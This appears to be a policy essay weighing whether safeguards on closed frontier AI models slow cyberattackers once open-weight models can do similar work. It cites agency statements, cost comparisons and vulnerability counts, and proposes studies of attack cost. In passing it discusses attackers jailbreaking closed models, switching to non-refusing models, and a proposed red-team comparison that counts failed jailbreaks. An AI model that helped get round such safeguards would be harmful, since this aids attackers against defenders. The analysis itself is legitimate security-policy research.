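Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026, the leaders of six of their agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence sooner than industry anticipated, in months rather than years.

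Their advice was mostly familiar: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access to critical systems and rehearse for break-ins. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users. This is plausible, but the agencies don't mention open-weight models in their statement or say that restrictions have failed. Their advice makes sense either way, because an organisation that follows it will be harder to attack with any model.

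### The case that restrictions buy time

Fasano and colleagues argue that limiting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on the newest closed models also have to use models that are only as skilled as the best closed ones were several months ago. Against a hard target, that difference could decide whether the attack succeeds.

Restrictions on closed models do little to make attacks more expensive if open models can already carry them out. At list prices, the AI Security Institute's long test runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. Restrictions mainly hinder the most difficult attacks, which open models can't yet manage, so attackers have to jailbreak a closed model, hire experts or wait.

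Safeguards may also slow the open models' progress. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. How much distillation contributes to the open models' progress is uncertain, but if it explains much of it, blocking distillation helps preserve the closed models' lead.

### The case that they mainly burden defenders

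Bianco argues that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while defenders put up with restrictions in return for a shrinking advantage. He writes that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after developers banned them. If so, the bans also made those groups harder to watch. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its servers.

Open weights also benefit defenders. A hospital can analyse an intrusion without sending patient records to an outside company, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through, as happened to users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the hospital has to provide its own access controls, logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

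Open models can find flaws too. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them medium to high severity. The company counted these discoveries itself, so the figure has the same weakness as the early Glasswing totals. Still, it supports Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers can benefit from tools that don't depend on a closed developer's approval.

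A defender with the hardware and expertise can switch to GLM or Kimi when Fable refuses, just as an attacker can, which weakens the complaint about restrictions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, cited by The Next Web, objects that attackers adapt faster than hospitals do.

Both arguments can be right about different requests. If a free model can write a proof of concept just as well, blocking it on a closed model slows defenders and barely delays an attacker. Blocking work that only the newest closed models can do still causes a real delay. Developers should therefore relax particular restrictions as open models catch up, as Anthropic's rule for finding flaws already allows.

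### What would settle the argument

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in early autumn that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have accelerated existing trends without causing a disaster. The release of GLM-5.3's weights provided a natural test of that argument. More than a month later, little seemed to have changed, but a wave of serious vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell, came in October. On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

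The number of disclosed vulnerabilities can't show whether restrictions on closed models held attackers back, because defenders searching with AI raise it too. The number of zero-days used in attacks is better evidence. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase by mid-September and suspected that attackers were doing well enough with old flaws. A sharp rise in the months after the release of a capable open model would suggest that the earlier restrictions had prevented some attacks. No rise would probably mean either that the delay before the release prevented little or that defenders used it to fix flaws. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws found during early access had fixes installed before the open model was released.

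Investigators could also report which models attackers used. If criminals keep risking bans to use Claude or GPT when capable open models are free, they must be getting something from the closed models that the open ones lack. Restrictions on closed models do less to prevent serious attacks if most of those attacks use open models.

A controlled comparison would be more direct. Skilled testers could attempt the same attacks with an open model, with a closed model through an ordinary account, and with a closed model through trusted access, while researchers recorded the time and money spent. The difference between the open model and the ordinary account would show how much the safeguards delay attackers, and the difference between the two kinds of account would show how much they hinder unverified defenders. Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox exploits already provide the open-model cost for one kind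 of attack. Researchers could compare it with the cost of getting the same exploits from Fable or Astra through an ordinary account, including the failed jailbreaks and banned accounts.
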